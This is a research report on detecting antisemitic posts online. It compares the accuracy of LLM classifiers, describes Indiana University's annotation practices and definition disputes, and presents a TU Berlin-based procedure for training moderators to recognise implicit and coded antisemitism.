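The organisation compares its models' "weighted F1" of around 0.9 with scores of 0.69 to 0.77 for earlier systems. Weighted F1 averages the scores for antisemitic and harmless posts according to how common each is, whereas the earlier figures appear to cover only antisemitic posts. The GPT-3.5 model of 2024 would have a weighted F1 of about 0.95, higher than any of the newer models.

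*The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (Wiedemann and Wehrend, 2026) reports the most recent academic test of this kind. Wiedemann and Wehrend gave a range of open models a long German codebook with 26 categories of antisemitism and tested them on 803 posts from Facebook and Telegram. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, had a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.83. Llama 3.3 reached 0.79 on the same posts.

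Much of the difference between these scores and the older ones comes from the base rate, the share of posts in each test that are antisemitic. The last column of the table keeps each model's recall and false-alarm rate but assumes that 10% of posts are antisemitic, as in the 2024 test.

| Model | Source | Antisemitic share of test | F1 in test | F1 at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | Steffen and colleagues | 10% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
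| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Steffen and colleagues | 10% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | Blue Square Alliance | 37% | 0.89 | about 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wiedemann and Wehrend | about 36% | 0.83 | about 0.64 |

This means the rise from 0.77 to 0.89 doesn't prove progress. Gemma 4 isn't necessarily worse than GPT-3.5, though, because the two were tested on different posts. Wiedemann and Wehrend chose many of their posts because an LLM had already flagged them, so even the harmless ones tended to be difficult.

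For the same reason, a score from a test set like this does not apply to a whole platform. Wiedemann and Wehrend used a faster model, gpt-oss-120b, to label 125,718 posts. It had wrongly flagged roughly 17% of the harmless posts in the test set, but it flagged fewer than 2% of the Facebook posts it labelled, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far lower.

#### How good are the reference labels?

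LLMs are now accurate enough that mistakes in the human labels noticeably affect test results. In Wiedemann and Wehrend's study, a second coder labelled a random half of the posts and agreed with the expert on about 86% of them. Gemma 4's labels matched the expert's on 88% of the full set. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the second coder was not an expert on antisemitism and the researchers had refined the prompt using the same posts.

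Weber and colleagues had three annotators recheck 313 newspaper comments on which GPT-4o disagreed with the original label. The annotators changed 201 of the labels, so some of the model's apparent errors were human labelling errors. With the corrected labels, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.75 with the simplest prompt. Nobody rechecked the comments on which GPT-4o and the original label agreed, so mistakes they shared stayed in the data, and the new score is probably too high.

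### Which errors remain

Keyword bias has shrunk the most. Wang and Song tested four LLMs in September 2026 on sentences that were identical except for the group they named. The group named made little difference to the rate of false alarms on harmless sentences. But Jews were not among the seven groups, so the result is only indirect evidence about words such as "Juden". Single words can still cause LLM errors. The models Patel and colleagues tested misclassified the first name of the baseball player Kiké Hernández as a slur.

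The group named in a sentence now has a greater effect on what some models miss. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups, and its explanations often described the missed sentences as expressions of the author's personal dislike.

False flags on counter-speech are less common but still occur. Wiedemann and Wehrend added the author's name to each post so that a model could recognise, for example, a report by the Jewish weekly *Jüdische Allgemeine*. This reduced Llama 3.3's false alarms by about a sixth. It did not help the newest models, which seemed able to recognise reporting and criticism from the text alone. Yet in Wang and Song's test, the 2026 model MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate in order to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned that the words were quoted but still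 treated them as objectionable. At that rate, 12,000 tweets condemning an antisemitic remark would produce almost 1,900 false flags. Triage based on the model's confidence would catch few of them, because MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors.

LLMs are probably much better than Perspective at recognising implicit antisemitism, judging by their recall on Blue Square Alliance's posts. None of these studies repeated the test that replaced "Jew" with "globalist" on an LLM, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Rarer forms of antisemitism are still difficult for LLMs to classify. gpt-oss-120b had an F1 of 0.74 for conspiracy theories about Jewish power but only 0.38 for claims that Jews are liars by nature. Its F1 was below 0.5 for about half of the categories. Some categories had fewer than ten examples, and on several the two human coders hardly agreed with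 each other.

Missing context has caused errors in all three generations of tools, and a better model cannot fix this if it receives only the text of a post. Patel and colleagues examined antisemitic tweets that the models had missed and found that they themselves could not have identified some of them from the text alone. Many of the highest scores come from tests that exclude such posts. People who check an LLM's output therefore need to see the thread, and their sample should include enough replies and quotations to measure the errors on those separately.

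## Training annotators to label antisemitic posts at Indiana University

Annotators at Indiana University study antisemitism before they label any tweets. They work in a laboratory at the university's Institute for the Study of Contemporary Antisemitism (ISCA), where Gunther Jikeli is associate director. The tests of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 on 6,941 tweets used this laboratory's labels as the correct answers, so the results depend on how the annotators chose those labels.

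### Recruitment and the written guideline

Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling (2019) described the first version of the programme in *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content*. The annotators were graduate students who had taken classes on antisemitism and undergraduates on Jikeli's course about antisemitism in social media. Later papers call the annotators experts, meaning that each had taken at least one university course on antisemitism or had similar training or research experience. They also practised on test samples before starting.

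The annotators apply the IHRA definition, but it is too brief to use alone. It refers to stereotypical allegations about Jews but names only a few. The team therefore went through histories of antisemitism and listed the stereotypes that have recurred over 2,000 years, from supposed crimes such as poisoning wells to flattering ideas such as a natural gift for money. A list of symbols includes the number 18, which stands for "Adolf Hitler", and hissing noises that imitate gas.

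Annotators judge the message and how readers are likely to take it, whatever the author intended. An automated account that posts random lines from Shakespeare can therefore post an antisemitic tweet. Sharing a link to antisemitic material without comment counts as spreading it, but sharing it with obvious sarcasm does not. The team wrote its clarifications after annotators labelled some tweets differently in a preliminary study.

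### From a live tweet to a final label

The annotators work in an online tool called the Annotation Portal, which Jikeli, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Detecting Anti-Jewish Messages on Social Media*. The portal displays a live tweet above a form. Annotators who are unsure what the tweet means open the thread, the replies and, if necessary, the author's other tweets. They then choose one of five answers, from "confident antisemitic" to "confident not antisemitic", with "I don't know" in the middle.

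Annotators who choose either of the two answers that label a tweet antisemitic must also select the section of the definition that applies. If no section applies, the tweet counts as not antisemitic, however offensive the annotator finds it. Annotators can tick a box to record that they disagree with the definition on that tweet, either because it excludes a tweet they find offensive or because it covers one that seems harmless to them. A separate scale records how negative the tweet is about Jews, Judaism or Israel. The box and the scale let annotators express their own opinion without changing the main label.

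Background knowledge can change whether an annotator labels a post antisemitic. In the 2019 study, one tweet read "There is a large Jewish population in the neighborhood and school", in reply to someone who had asked why people said so little about the Parkland school gunman's antisemitism and racism. One annotator took it to mean that Jews had suppressed the story. But the tweet's author often criticised racism, and was more likely pointing out that the gunman had attacked a school with many Jewish pupils. Another annotator labelled a tweet by the Middle East Media Research Institute antisemitic, not knowing that the organisation tracks antisemitism to expose it.

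Annotators need one to two minutes per tweet on average and can rarely label more than 100 a day before quality suffers. Since two people label every tweet, a set of 6,941 takes about 139 working days of annotator time, not counting training or discussion.

Using live tweets also means losing those that go offline. The 2021 dataset excludes 1,087 of the 5,224 tweets sampled because they were no longer online or were not in English. In 2019 the team noticed that many deleted tweets looked antisemitic, so its datasets probably contain too few of the tweets that Twitter removed.

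The two annotators work separately, then discuss every tweet that only one of them called antisemitic. They often disagreed because one of them was tired, had overlooked something or did not know the background. For the 2021 dataset, the pairs initially disagreed on 315 tweets. After three rounds of discussion they still disagreed on two, which the team left out.

### What the agreement figures show

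In 2023, Jikeli, Karali and colleagues published a larger dataset in *Antisemitic Messages?*, using eight annotators instead of five. The table compares the three papers.

| Paper | Tweets | Antisemitic | Kappa before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, tweets with "Jew" or words that begin with it | 172 | 31 or 21, depending on the annotator (18% or 12%) | not reported |
| 2019, tweets with "Israel" | 247 | 31 or 23, depending on the annotator (13% or 9%) | not reported |
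| 2021 | 4,137 | 933 (23%) | −0.01 to 0.89, by sample |
| 2023 | 6,941 | 1,250 (18%) | 0.66 overall |

The 2019 paper gives 14% and 11% for the "Israel" sample, but these percentages don't match its counts.

The antisemitic share fell from 23% to 18% after the mix of search terms changed, so the drop does not mean that antisemitism on Twitter declined. Half of the antisemitic tweets in the 2021 dataset came from searches for a rare slur that equates Zionists with Nazis. The 2023 dataset added seven samples, all from searches for "Jews" or "Israel", so tweets found by searching for the slur made up a smaller share of the total. Among tweets found by searching for "Jews", the antisemitic share hardly changed, from 11.1% to 10.5%.

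These figures do not show whether annotators agreed more as the training and the guideline improved. The 2019 paper has no kappa, and two annotators with similar totals may have flagged different tweets. The 2023 dataset appears to include the 11 samples from 2021, so the two papers are not separate tests. It is also unclear whether the 0.66 is an average or a pooled figure. If it is an average, agreement rose, because the 11 kappas from 2021 average 0.58. If it is pooled, agreement fell, because pooling all the 2021 tweets gives roughly 0.75. The pooled figure is higher because annotators easily agree that most tweets with the Zionist slur are antisemitic and most of the others are not.

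Some pairs of annotators agreed much less than the overall figures suggest. In one 2021 sample of tweets with "Israel", one annotator called 17 tweets antisemitic and the other called 2. They disagreed on all 19, but gave the same label to 94.4% of the sample. Kappa was −0.01. Jikeli and colleagues attributed the low kappa to the rarity of antisemitic tweets and pointed to another measure, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.94, or "almost perfect" agreement. Kappa was the more useful figure here because the work was meant to find antisemitic tweets, and the two annotators had not found any of the same ones.

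Discussion can produce new rules as well as corrected labels. Two annotators disagreed on 74 tweets containing an older slur for Jews, largely because bots had posted the slur among seemingly random words. The annotators decided that such a tweet was antisemitic if a reader would understand the slur to mean a group of people, a rule that later annotators can also apply. Discussion may also lead one annotator to give way to a more confident colleague, though none of the three papers tests this. Kappa is close to 1 after discussion, but Jikeli and colleagues call that value artificial because kappa assumes that people label independently.

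The programme has continued on a smaller scale. ISCA's annotators used the portal to label 292 popular tweets from September 2023 to May 2024 for *Antisemitism on X* (2025). ISCA also runs competitions in which school and university students attend short workshops, then collect and label their own posts. ISCA's *Announcing the Winners of the 2025 Datathon & Machine Learning Competition* reports that the winning team had a kappa of 0.54 on 355 tweets. The laboratory's kappa was 0.66, but on different posts, so the gap does not show how much a full university course improves agreement.

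### Labels from activists, crowdworkers and volunteers

*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists, who knew the subject, with labels from amateurs on a crowdsourcing site, who might not. Both groups labelled the same 6,909 tweets for racism and sexism. The activists found hate in 15% of the tweets, while the amateurs, by majority vote, found it in 26%.

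The amateurs agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.57), but their majority label agreed much less with the activists' labels (kappa 0.34). They seem to have shared an idea of hate that the activists rejected. On tweets where the amateurs were unanimous, agreement with the activists was higher (kappa 0.70). Waseem therefore suggests that experts concentrate on the tweets that amateurs disagree on. This would save a lot of expert time but leave the amateurs' shared mistakes uncorrected.

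Classifiers trained on the activists' labels had an F1 score of about 0.91, compared with 0.86 for those trained on the amateurs'. But Waseem tested each classifier on labels from the same group that had labelled its training data, so the scores do not show whose labels were better.

The Indiana team also found that untrained people label too many tweets antisemitic. Undergraduates labelled four samples for a class project, and only 21% to 46% of the tweets they called antisemitic were antisemitic according to the final labels. The figure for trained annotators was at least 76% before they discussed their labels. The comparison favours the trained annotators because their discussions produced the final labels, but the gap is large. The students may have had trouble telling counter-speech from antisemitism.

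Crowdworkers did better in the TikTok study of hostility towards immigrants. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowdworkers' answers. The expert agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers (kappa 0.65) more than the crowdworkers agreed with each other (kappa 0.47), the reverse of Waseem's result. Recognising open hostility to immigrants may require less specialist knowledge.

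The ADL looks for knowledge that comes from experience. According to *The Online Hate Index*, volunteers from the Jewish community label posts to train the ADL's antisemitism classifier, with guidance from its experts. The ADL argues that tools created without the groups they are meant to protect are likely to serve those groups less well. Its fact sheet gives no figures for agreement or accuracy, so there is no way to compare the volunteers with Indiana's annotators.

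The Indiana team expected training and attentiveness to matter more than an annotator's background, but had little evidence for this. One of the four annotators in 2019 was Jewish and flagged slightly fewer tweets than a non-Jewish partner. However, *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) found that the political views and sexist attitudes of 109 crowdworkers affected how often they agreed with experts when labelling sexist tweets.

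### Experiments on instructions and training

Researchers can isolate the effect of training by randomly assigning annotators to groups that receive different instructions. Comparing experts with amateurs can't isolate it, because they differ in many ways besides training.

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on refugees. A group of 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Agreement was very low in both groups, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the question, and the definition did not consistently raise it. But people who saw the definition wanted to ban 33% of the tweets on average, compared with 18% for the others.

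Detailed guidelines had a much larger effect on agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets.

| Instructions | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
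| Apply a definition with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

This is good evidence for spelling out a definition, as the Indiana team does, but it doesn't show that the labels were more accurate. If annotators had been told to label every tweet containing the word "border" as hateful, they would probably have agreed even more.

There is much less evidence on accuracy. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) compares two annotators who received written criteria and five hours of training with two who received neither. The trained pair rated their confidence at 4.5 and 4 out of 5, while the other two rated theirs at 2 and 3. Confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, and two people per group are too few to separate the effect of training from personal differences.

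*HateBuffer* (2025) tests software that softens the wording of hateful posts to protect moderators' mental health. In a simulated moderation task with 80 participants, the software did not reduce accuracy. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies how people become more competent by labelling examples of social influence. It also cites earlier work in which annotators became less consistent with their own labels over time, which is a reason to keep checking people after their initial training.

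None of these experiments tested whether training makes working moderators more accurate. A platform could test this by training a randomly chosen half of its moderators before the rest. Outside specialists would then label a sample of the posts that both groups had moderated, without knowing who had moderated each one.

### When annotators agree on a wrong label

In the 2019 study, two annotators independently labelled a tweet about Pikachu, a Pokémon character, antisemitic, but both may have misread it. The poster, a Malaysian model, had written that the name sounds like "Pick a Jew" and was part of a plot to corrupt young Muslims. When the team checked the replies and the poster's earlier tweets, it found signs that the tweet might be a joke about such conspiracy theories. Some readers had taken it as a joke and others seriously. The matching labels had not shown that the tweet was ambiguous,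 and the team could not establish what the poster meant.

More context or a better-informed annotator can correct such mistakes, but neither helps when annotators fully understand a post and disagree about the definition they apply to it.

### The dispute over the definition

Jikeli and colleagues chose the IHRA definition because its authors worked closely with major Jewish organisations, and because it covers present-day antisemitism with many examples. By 2023 more than 30 governments and international organisations had endorsed it, which makes studies easier to compare. Under the definition, criticising Israel as one would any other country is not antisemitic, and whether its examples count as antisemitic depends on context.

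Critics of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition of antisemitism object that seven of its 11 examples concern Israel and that people can use them to label harsh political criticism antisemitic. Kenneth Stern, who led the drafting of the original text, has opposed its use to police speech at universities.

Indiana's 2019 guideline explicitly addresses some of the most disputed points. The IHRA text lists calling the existence of a State of Israel racist as an example of antisemitism. Under the guideline, calling Israel an apartheid state can therefore be antisemitic too, though not every accusation of racism against Israel is. The guideline also treats the claim that Israel is committing genocide against the Palestinians as a comparison with the Nazis. South Africa made that accusation at the International Court of Justice in December 2023, so an annotator who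 followed the guideline literally would have to label a tweet endorsing South Africa's case antisemitic.

In 2021 about 200 scholars published an alternative, the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism. It defines antisemitism as discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews. Under its guidelines, holding Jews collectively responsible for Israel's conduct is antisemitic on the face of it, while opposing Zionism, supporting a boycott or comparing Israel with apartheid is not antisemitic in itself. Critics argue that hatred of Jews often takes the form of hatred of Israel, and that listing what is not antisemitic makes such hatred easier to excuse.

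The two definitions can produce different labels for the same post. Both Indiana annotators labelled a retweet antisemitic because it linked to a video in which Richard Falk, a former UN official, called Israel an apartheid state and said the Jewish state should cease to exist. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, the apartheid charge would not be enough to label the post antisemitic. The label would depend on whether Falk wanted equal rights for Jews in whatever replaced the state.

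The effect of the choice of definition depends on the sample. In the sample from 30 October 2022, only three of the 18 tweets labelled antisemitic owed that label to the clause about Jewish self-determination. The effect on the 2023 dataset could be far larger, because 670 of its 1,250 antisemitic tweets came from searches for "Israel" or for the slur that equates Zionists with Nazis. Many of the 670 may be antisemitic under both definitions, but nobody can tell how many from the totals.

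The Indiana team handles disagreement with the definition by giving annotators a box to record it. Röttger and colleagues distinguish between labelling that records annotators' own beliefs and labelling that applies one chosen standard, and recommend that researchers decide in advance which they want. The box lets the team apply one standard while keeping a record of where annotators reject it. This is fairer to annotators and probably makes the labels more consistent, but it does not settle which standard is right.

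None of the three papers reports how often annotators ticked the box, and the 2023 release included only a yes-or-no label for each tweet. If the team also published which section of the definition each annotator selected, researchers who reject a section could find the tweets whose labels depend on it and relabel them.

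## Teaching moderators to read implicit antisemitism with the TU Berlin guide

Indiana's annotators take a university course on antisemitism and then spend a minute or two on each tweet. Few moderators get that much preparation or time. They can instead study a free guide from the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), which takes less time than a course, though nobody seems to have tested whether this improves their decisions.

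The guide came out of Decoding Antisemitism, the project that supplied the comments Steffen and colleagues used to test Perspective. In 2020, its researchers, many of them linguists, began studying comments on British, French and German news stories. The Alfred Landecker Foundation funded the work until late 2024, and the method is still in use. Decoding Antisemitism's *The Intervals Are Shrinking* (2026) applies it to 1,600 YouTube comments about the March 2026 attack on Temple Israel in the United States.

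*Decoding Antisemitism* (Becker, Troschke and colleagues, 2024) describes 46 antisemitic concepts, or recurring ideas, such as Jewish greed or a Jewish plot to rule the world. It draws on more than 130,000 comments, and its intended readers include people who work in social media moderation.

Most of the guide is about implicit antisemitism, in which the writer leaves part of the idea for readers to fill in. Writers can do this with coded terms, irony, allusions or rhetorical questions. *Decoding implicit hate speech* (Becker and Troschke, 2023) cites a study of 304 reader comments on two news sites that compared Israel with Nazi Germany. Only one comment made the comparison explicitly. In a separate set of about 1,200 comments on George Soros, close reading found that roughly 15% were antisemitic, but a search for typical words had found only a small fraction of these.

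### How an entry works

The entry on conspiracy theories begins with the history of the idea, from rumours during the medieval plague, through the forged "Protocols of the Elders of Zion", to present-day theories such as QAnon. It then gives a short list of identifying characteristics. A comment needs only one of them to fit the category.

The guide then presents real comments with explanations, first explicit and then implicit. One implicit example urges readers to google "Dancing Israelis". The guide explains that the phrase refers to a claim that Israel's secret services were behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. A reader who doesn't know this claim won't understand the phrase. Blue Square Alliance's prompt for LLMs did not mention the claim, and *Decoding antisemitism online* (Becker, Blatter and Stanevich, 2026) reports that only one of the top models recognised a post that used the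 phrase.

The entry ends with similar comments that are not antisemitic or can't be shown to be. In one, the writer doubts that Benjamin Netanyahu, then a former Israeli prime minister, was really vaccinated against Covid on camera. The writer accuses all politicians of faking it, so the comment doesn't single Netanyahu out as a Jew. These examples may be the most useful part of the entry for moderators, who have to tell such comments apart from antisemitic ones all day.

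Moderators using the guide assess what a comment communicates, whatever its author intended or believes. The guide also gives a rule of thumb that a claim about a particular event, even a false one, is less likely to be antisemitic than a claim about what Jews or Israelis always do.

The guide builds its entries on the IHRA definition of antisemitism and treats calling Israel an apartheid state as antisemitic. The editors expected some readers to disagree and wrote each entry to stand alone, so a platform with a narrower definition can leave some entries out.

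The guide is harder to teach from because it prints many comments without their threads. For example, it lists "Follow the money" as an implicit reference to Jewish power. That meaning may have been clear in the original conversation, but without it the comment could be about almost anything, and a trainee might learn to suspect the phrase itself. Trainers should put such examples back into a thread before using them.

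### From method to procedure

Becker and Troschke break a comment into units of meaning, relate each one to the thread and work out what the writer left unsaid. To do this, coders need to know the language, the context of the comment, and the wider world, including the history of antisemitism. The first five steps below adapt this method and the guide's rules to moderation. The sixth is added for platforms because their users can appeal.

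1. **Read the thread.** Look at the article or video, the comment being answered and any replies.
2. **Identify the referent.** Work out who "they", "the lobby" or "those people" are.
3. **Recover the unstated premise.** Write out the sentence that a reader must supply for the comment to make sense.
4. **Match it to a concept.** Find the entry and check the premise against its list of characteristics.
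5. **Test an innocent reading.** Look for another meaning that fits both the words and the thread.
6. **Record the reason.** Note the referent, the premise, the concept and why the innocent reading failed or held.

Step 2 already matters in some platform rules. The American Jewish Committee (AJC) reports in *Strategies for Digital Platforms and Technology Companies* that since July 2024 Meta has removed attacks on "Zionists" when the word stands for Jews or Israelis and the post contains, for example, an antisemitic stereotype or a call for harm. To apply that rule, a moderator has to decide whom the word refers to.

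Step 5 needs a clear standard, but the project has published two different ones. In 2023 Becker and Troschke told coders to choose the more likely meaning of an ambiguous comment. The 2024 guide tells readers to label a comment "not antisemitic" whenever a second coherent reading exists. Suppose a moderator thinks a comment is 80% likely to be antisemitic but can see a coherent innocent reading. The moderator would label it antisemitic under the 2023 rule but not under the 2024 rule. A platform should pick one rule before training moderators, or those who read a post the same way will still label it differently. The four cases below use the 2024 rule.

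### Four posts, step by step

**"And it used to be the star..."** The foundation that funded the project quotes this comment about Covid vaccination in *And it used to be the star*. None of its words would be on a list of hateful terms. In this context, "it" probably means whatever now sets unvaccinated people apart, such as a vaccine certificate. The star is the yellow star that the Nazis forced Jews to wear. The Algemeiner's *‘Not Vaccinated’* (2021) describes how opponents of vaccination have used it. The comment implies that governments treat unvaccinated people as the Nazis treated Jews.

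This fits the guide's entry on Holocaust distortion, which includes equating the Holocaust with the introduction of vaccine certificates. The entry also discusses a French commenter who called France's health pass the "paSS", a pun on the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. The guide does not count this as antisemitic, because the SS committed many other crimes and the commenter may not have meant the Holocaust. The yellow star is harder to read as a reference to something else, because the Nazis used it to mark Jews.

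An innocent reading would need support from the thread. If the previous comment had described protesters dressed as camp prisoners, "And it used to be the star" could be a weary remark about their last costume. Without such context, the comment is antisemitic under the guide, and the foundation also reads it as playing down Nazi crimes. The moderator might note: "Star = Nazi badge for Jews. Equates vaccine rules with persecution. Holocaust distortion. Nothing in thread suggests writer is mocking protesters." Removal is a separate decision, since a platform may ban Holocaust denial but allow comparisons like this one.

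In an invented example, someone comments **"The globalists are laughing at us"** under an article about energy prices. The guide lists "globalist elites" as a coded form of the idea that Jews rule the world. But the same chapter says that theories such as the "Great Reset", which accuses a global elite of planning to remake society, are not antisemitic in themselves if they don't refer to Jews. If the article is the only context, the comment stays up. If the comment replies to a post that blames the Rothschilds, a Jewish banking family often targeted by conspiracy theories, "globalists" clearly refers to Jews and the comment is antisemitic.

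Suppose a comment answers a post that blames Bill Gates, Klaus Schwab and George Soros. Soros is Jewish and the other two are not. The commenter may be angry at rich people who influence governments, or may see Soros as the head of a Jewish plot and the others as his helpers. The thread supports both readings, and rereading it more carefully won't settle which is right. Under the guide's rule, the label is "not antisemitic", but the moderator should also record the doubt. That note would help a colleague if the commenter later made the meaning clear, and it would stop the platform from using the comment as a clear example of harmless speech when training a classifier.

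An invented comment about a journalist reads, "Funny how (((Daniel Rosen))) always gets to write these stories." The triple parentheses mark him as Jewish, and "always gets to" suggests that someone arranges for him to get the stories. The unstated premise, that Jews control the press, belongs under the guide's entry on power. Without the parentheses, the comment might be an ordinary complaint about a newspaper's favourite reporter. They make an innocent reading hard to find, because the writer had no other reason to point out that Rosen is Jewish.

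Triple parentheses alone don't show that a post is antisemitic. Some Jewish users have put them around their own names in defiance, and a user may copy them to ask what they mean. A rule that removed every post containing them would also remove these users' posts, so the moderator has to check who typed them and about whom.

**"A man called my daughter a '[slur]' on the bus today. Nobody said a word."** The slur is explicit, so the moderator only has to judge whose view it expresses. The writer attributes it to the man on the bus and objects to the other passengers' silence. The innocent reading is much stronger, so the post stays up. A reply such as "He had a point" would be antisemitic even without a slur, because it endorses the insult.

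Trainers will need to supply their own examples of counter-speech, such as posts that quote a slur to condemn it. The guide's introduction mentions people who repeat antisemitic phrases sarcastically to oppose them, but the non-antisemitic examples in its chapters on conspiracy theories and on Holocaust distortion and denial include no counter-speech. In Blue Square Alliance's test of LLMs, one counter-speech post mocked a person who denied hating Jews and then said "the most rabid Nazi shit". Only one of the top models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched on, correctly identified the post as condemning that behaviour.

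### Comments after two attacks

Becker, Blatter and Stanevich describe two sets of YouTube comments whose meaning often depended more on the thread than on the words. The first set has more than 11,000 comments on British news coverage of the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The researchers judged about 36% to 38% of these comments antisemitic, compared with the usual 15% to 25%. Many commenters openly celebrated the killings.

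Even open hatred could get past a word list. One commenter called for Jews to be burned but swapped the first letters of two words. Another praised "the Austrian painter", meaning Hitler. Others posted paraglider emojis, which readers understood because some of the attackers had flown into Israel on paragliders.

The second set has 1,600 comments on the May 2025 killing of two Israeli embassy employees by a gunman at the Capital Jewish Museum in Washington. The researchers judged about 43% of the comments antisemitic, with the share ranging from 24% to 66% across eight news channels. Open celebration was rare in this set. Approval or justification of violence fell from the most common category to the third, and conspiracy theories rose from fourth to first.

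Some commenters mocked Jewish grief ironically, with Yiddish expressions such as "oy vey". The insult lay in the contrast between a joking phrase and a double murder. A filter for "oy vey" would mostly flag ordinary conversation.

Others denied that the attack was what it seemed. "Elias is a Jewish name", one wrote about the gunman. Under a report of the murders, this suggests that the killer was a Jew and that the attack was therefore not antisemitic, or that Jews had staged it. Either reading blames Jews for an attack on Jews. A word list would find only "Jewish", which also appears in the news reports and in messages of sympathy.

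A third group of comments treated the victims as guilty. One rhetorical question implied that they shared responsibility for the actions of a system they belonged to. The researchers also discuss the slogan "Free Palestine", which usually expresses support for Palestinian self-determination. The gunman had shouted "Free, free Palestine", so the same words under a report of the murders can signal approval of the killings. But the writer might also be answering another user's comment about Gaza. Under the 2024 rule, a moderator who has checked for such a comment and still finds both readings possible should leave the slogan up.

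The percentages don't represent YouTube as a whole, because the team chose news events that were likely to attract antisemitic comments. The team also used its own guide, and coders often disagreed about ambiguous comments, so another team might well report different shares. The examples are better evidence than the totals, because readers can see that a word list would miss them.

### A course for moderators

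The project trained its own coders, and parts of that training would suit a platform. Becker and Troschke found that differences between coders most likely came from their knowledge of the subject, so they recommend raising everyone's knowledge before coding begins. A course for moderators could start the same way. It would not have to cover all 46 concepts at once, and could begin with the ones that the platform's sample checks and successful appeals show moderators getting wrong.

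Trainees would then practise on examples in the same order as the guide's entries, starting with explicit comments, then implicit ones, then harmless ones that look similar. For each implicit comment, they should write down the missing premise before they see the explanation. Trainers can then easily tell whether a trainee chose the right label for the wrong reason, for example by flagging "globalist" on sight.

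Trainees then take a test in which they label new posts without seeing anyone else's answers. At least half of the posts should be innocent, including counter-speech and harsh political criticism. Specialists should agree on the answers beforehand and mark the posts that can't be decided. The trainer should report missed antisemitism and false accusations separately. If a moderator wrongly flags 10 of 100 innocent posts, their true error rate on such posts is probably between about 5% and 17%. That is precise enough to spot a serious problem, but not to rank moderators who differ by a few percentage points.

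After the test, trainees should discuss their mistakes, and sometimes the answer key will turn out to be wrong. At TU Berlin, coders took recurring disagreements to workshops and then updated the guidelines. They compared their labels often at first and less often once they understood the categories the same way.

Refreshers would repeat the test with recent posts, since examples go out of date quickly. The Algemeiner's *The Conspiracy Architecture Doesn’t Need Jews* describes 2,000 YouTube comments that researchers at New York University collected after a shooting at a press dinner in Washington in 2026. The shooting had no plausible connection to Jews or Israel, but commenters invented one, for instance by blaming the Israeli intelligence service Mossad. Moderators trained only on examples from 2021 would have known this kind of conspiracy theory without having seen it applied to the shooting.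 Refreshers can also introduce newly discovered terms.

The evidence for these parts is uneven.

| Part of the course | Basis | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Concept teaching | Practice at TU Berlin and Indiana | Indirect: detailed guidelines raised agreement in a randomised experiment, which did not test accuracy |
| Graded examples | Structure of the guide | None found; expert advice |
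| Blind test | Indiana's practice samples | Can measure errors; no evidence that it reduces them |
| Feedback | TU Berlin's coder discussions and workshops | Expert advice based on experience |
| Refreshers | TU Berlin's repeated agreement checks | Indirect: annotators in earlier research became less consistent over time |

AJC's recommendations are also expert advice. It wants platforms to combine automated detection with trained human reviewers, employ specialists in antisemitism and prepare for surges of hateful posts during crises. The proposals are sensible, but AJC doesn't report testing any of them.

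### Speed, transfer and false accusations

The guide has 556 pages, so moderators with only a few seconds per post can't consult it for every decision. They could learn the common concepts beforehand, keep the short lists of characteristics at hand and open the full entries only for difficult posts.

The extra time depends on how many posts need the slower reading. Suppose a moderator usually takes 10 seconds per post, but 20 posts in every 1,000 need two minutes. Reviewing all 1,000 then takes about 3 hours 23 minutes, compared with 2 hours 47 minutes without the slower readings. Spending two minutes on every post would take more than 33 hours.

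This works only if the moderator notices the right 20 posts. "And it used to be the star" looks harmless to someone who has never heard of the yellow star or doesn't think of it. The objection about speed is therefore strongest for the first glance, when the moderator has to rely on memory. Checking a sample of posts would show which codes moderators keep missing.

The concepts moderators learn in training about antisemitism largely won't help them with other kinds of hatred. Knowing the history of the yellow star, for example, doesn't help a moderator understand a coded insult to Roma or Muslims. Becker and Troschke's account supports this, because they trace differences between coders mainly to knowledge of the particular subject. AJC argues that systems able to identify antisemitism are often better at detecting extremism and manipulation too, since the narratives overlap. That may be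 true of some conspiracy theories, but AJC's claim is about systems and doesn't show that a trained moderator will recognise other hatreds.

The six steps could transfer more easily, since moderators can ask about the referent and the missing premise in any post. Nobody appears to have tested this either. A platform could do so with little extra work by adding posts about other groups to the blind test and giving it before and after the course. If scores improved only on antisemitism, the platform would need separate concept lessons for each kind of hatred, and perhaps separate specialists.

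The most serious objection to training moderators this way is that people who learn to look for codes will see them where there are none. Becker and Troschke warn that coders who spend all day looking for antisemitism can become oversensitive and find it where the evidence is weak.

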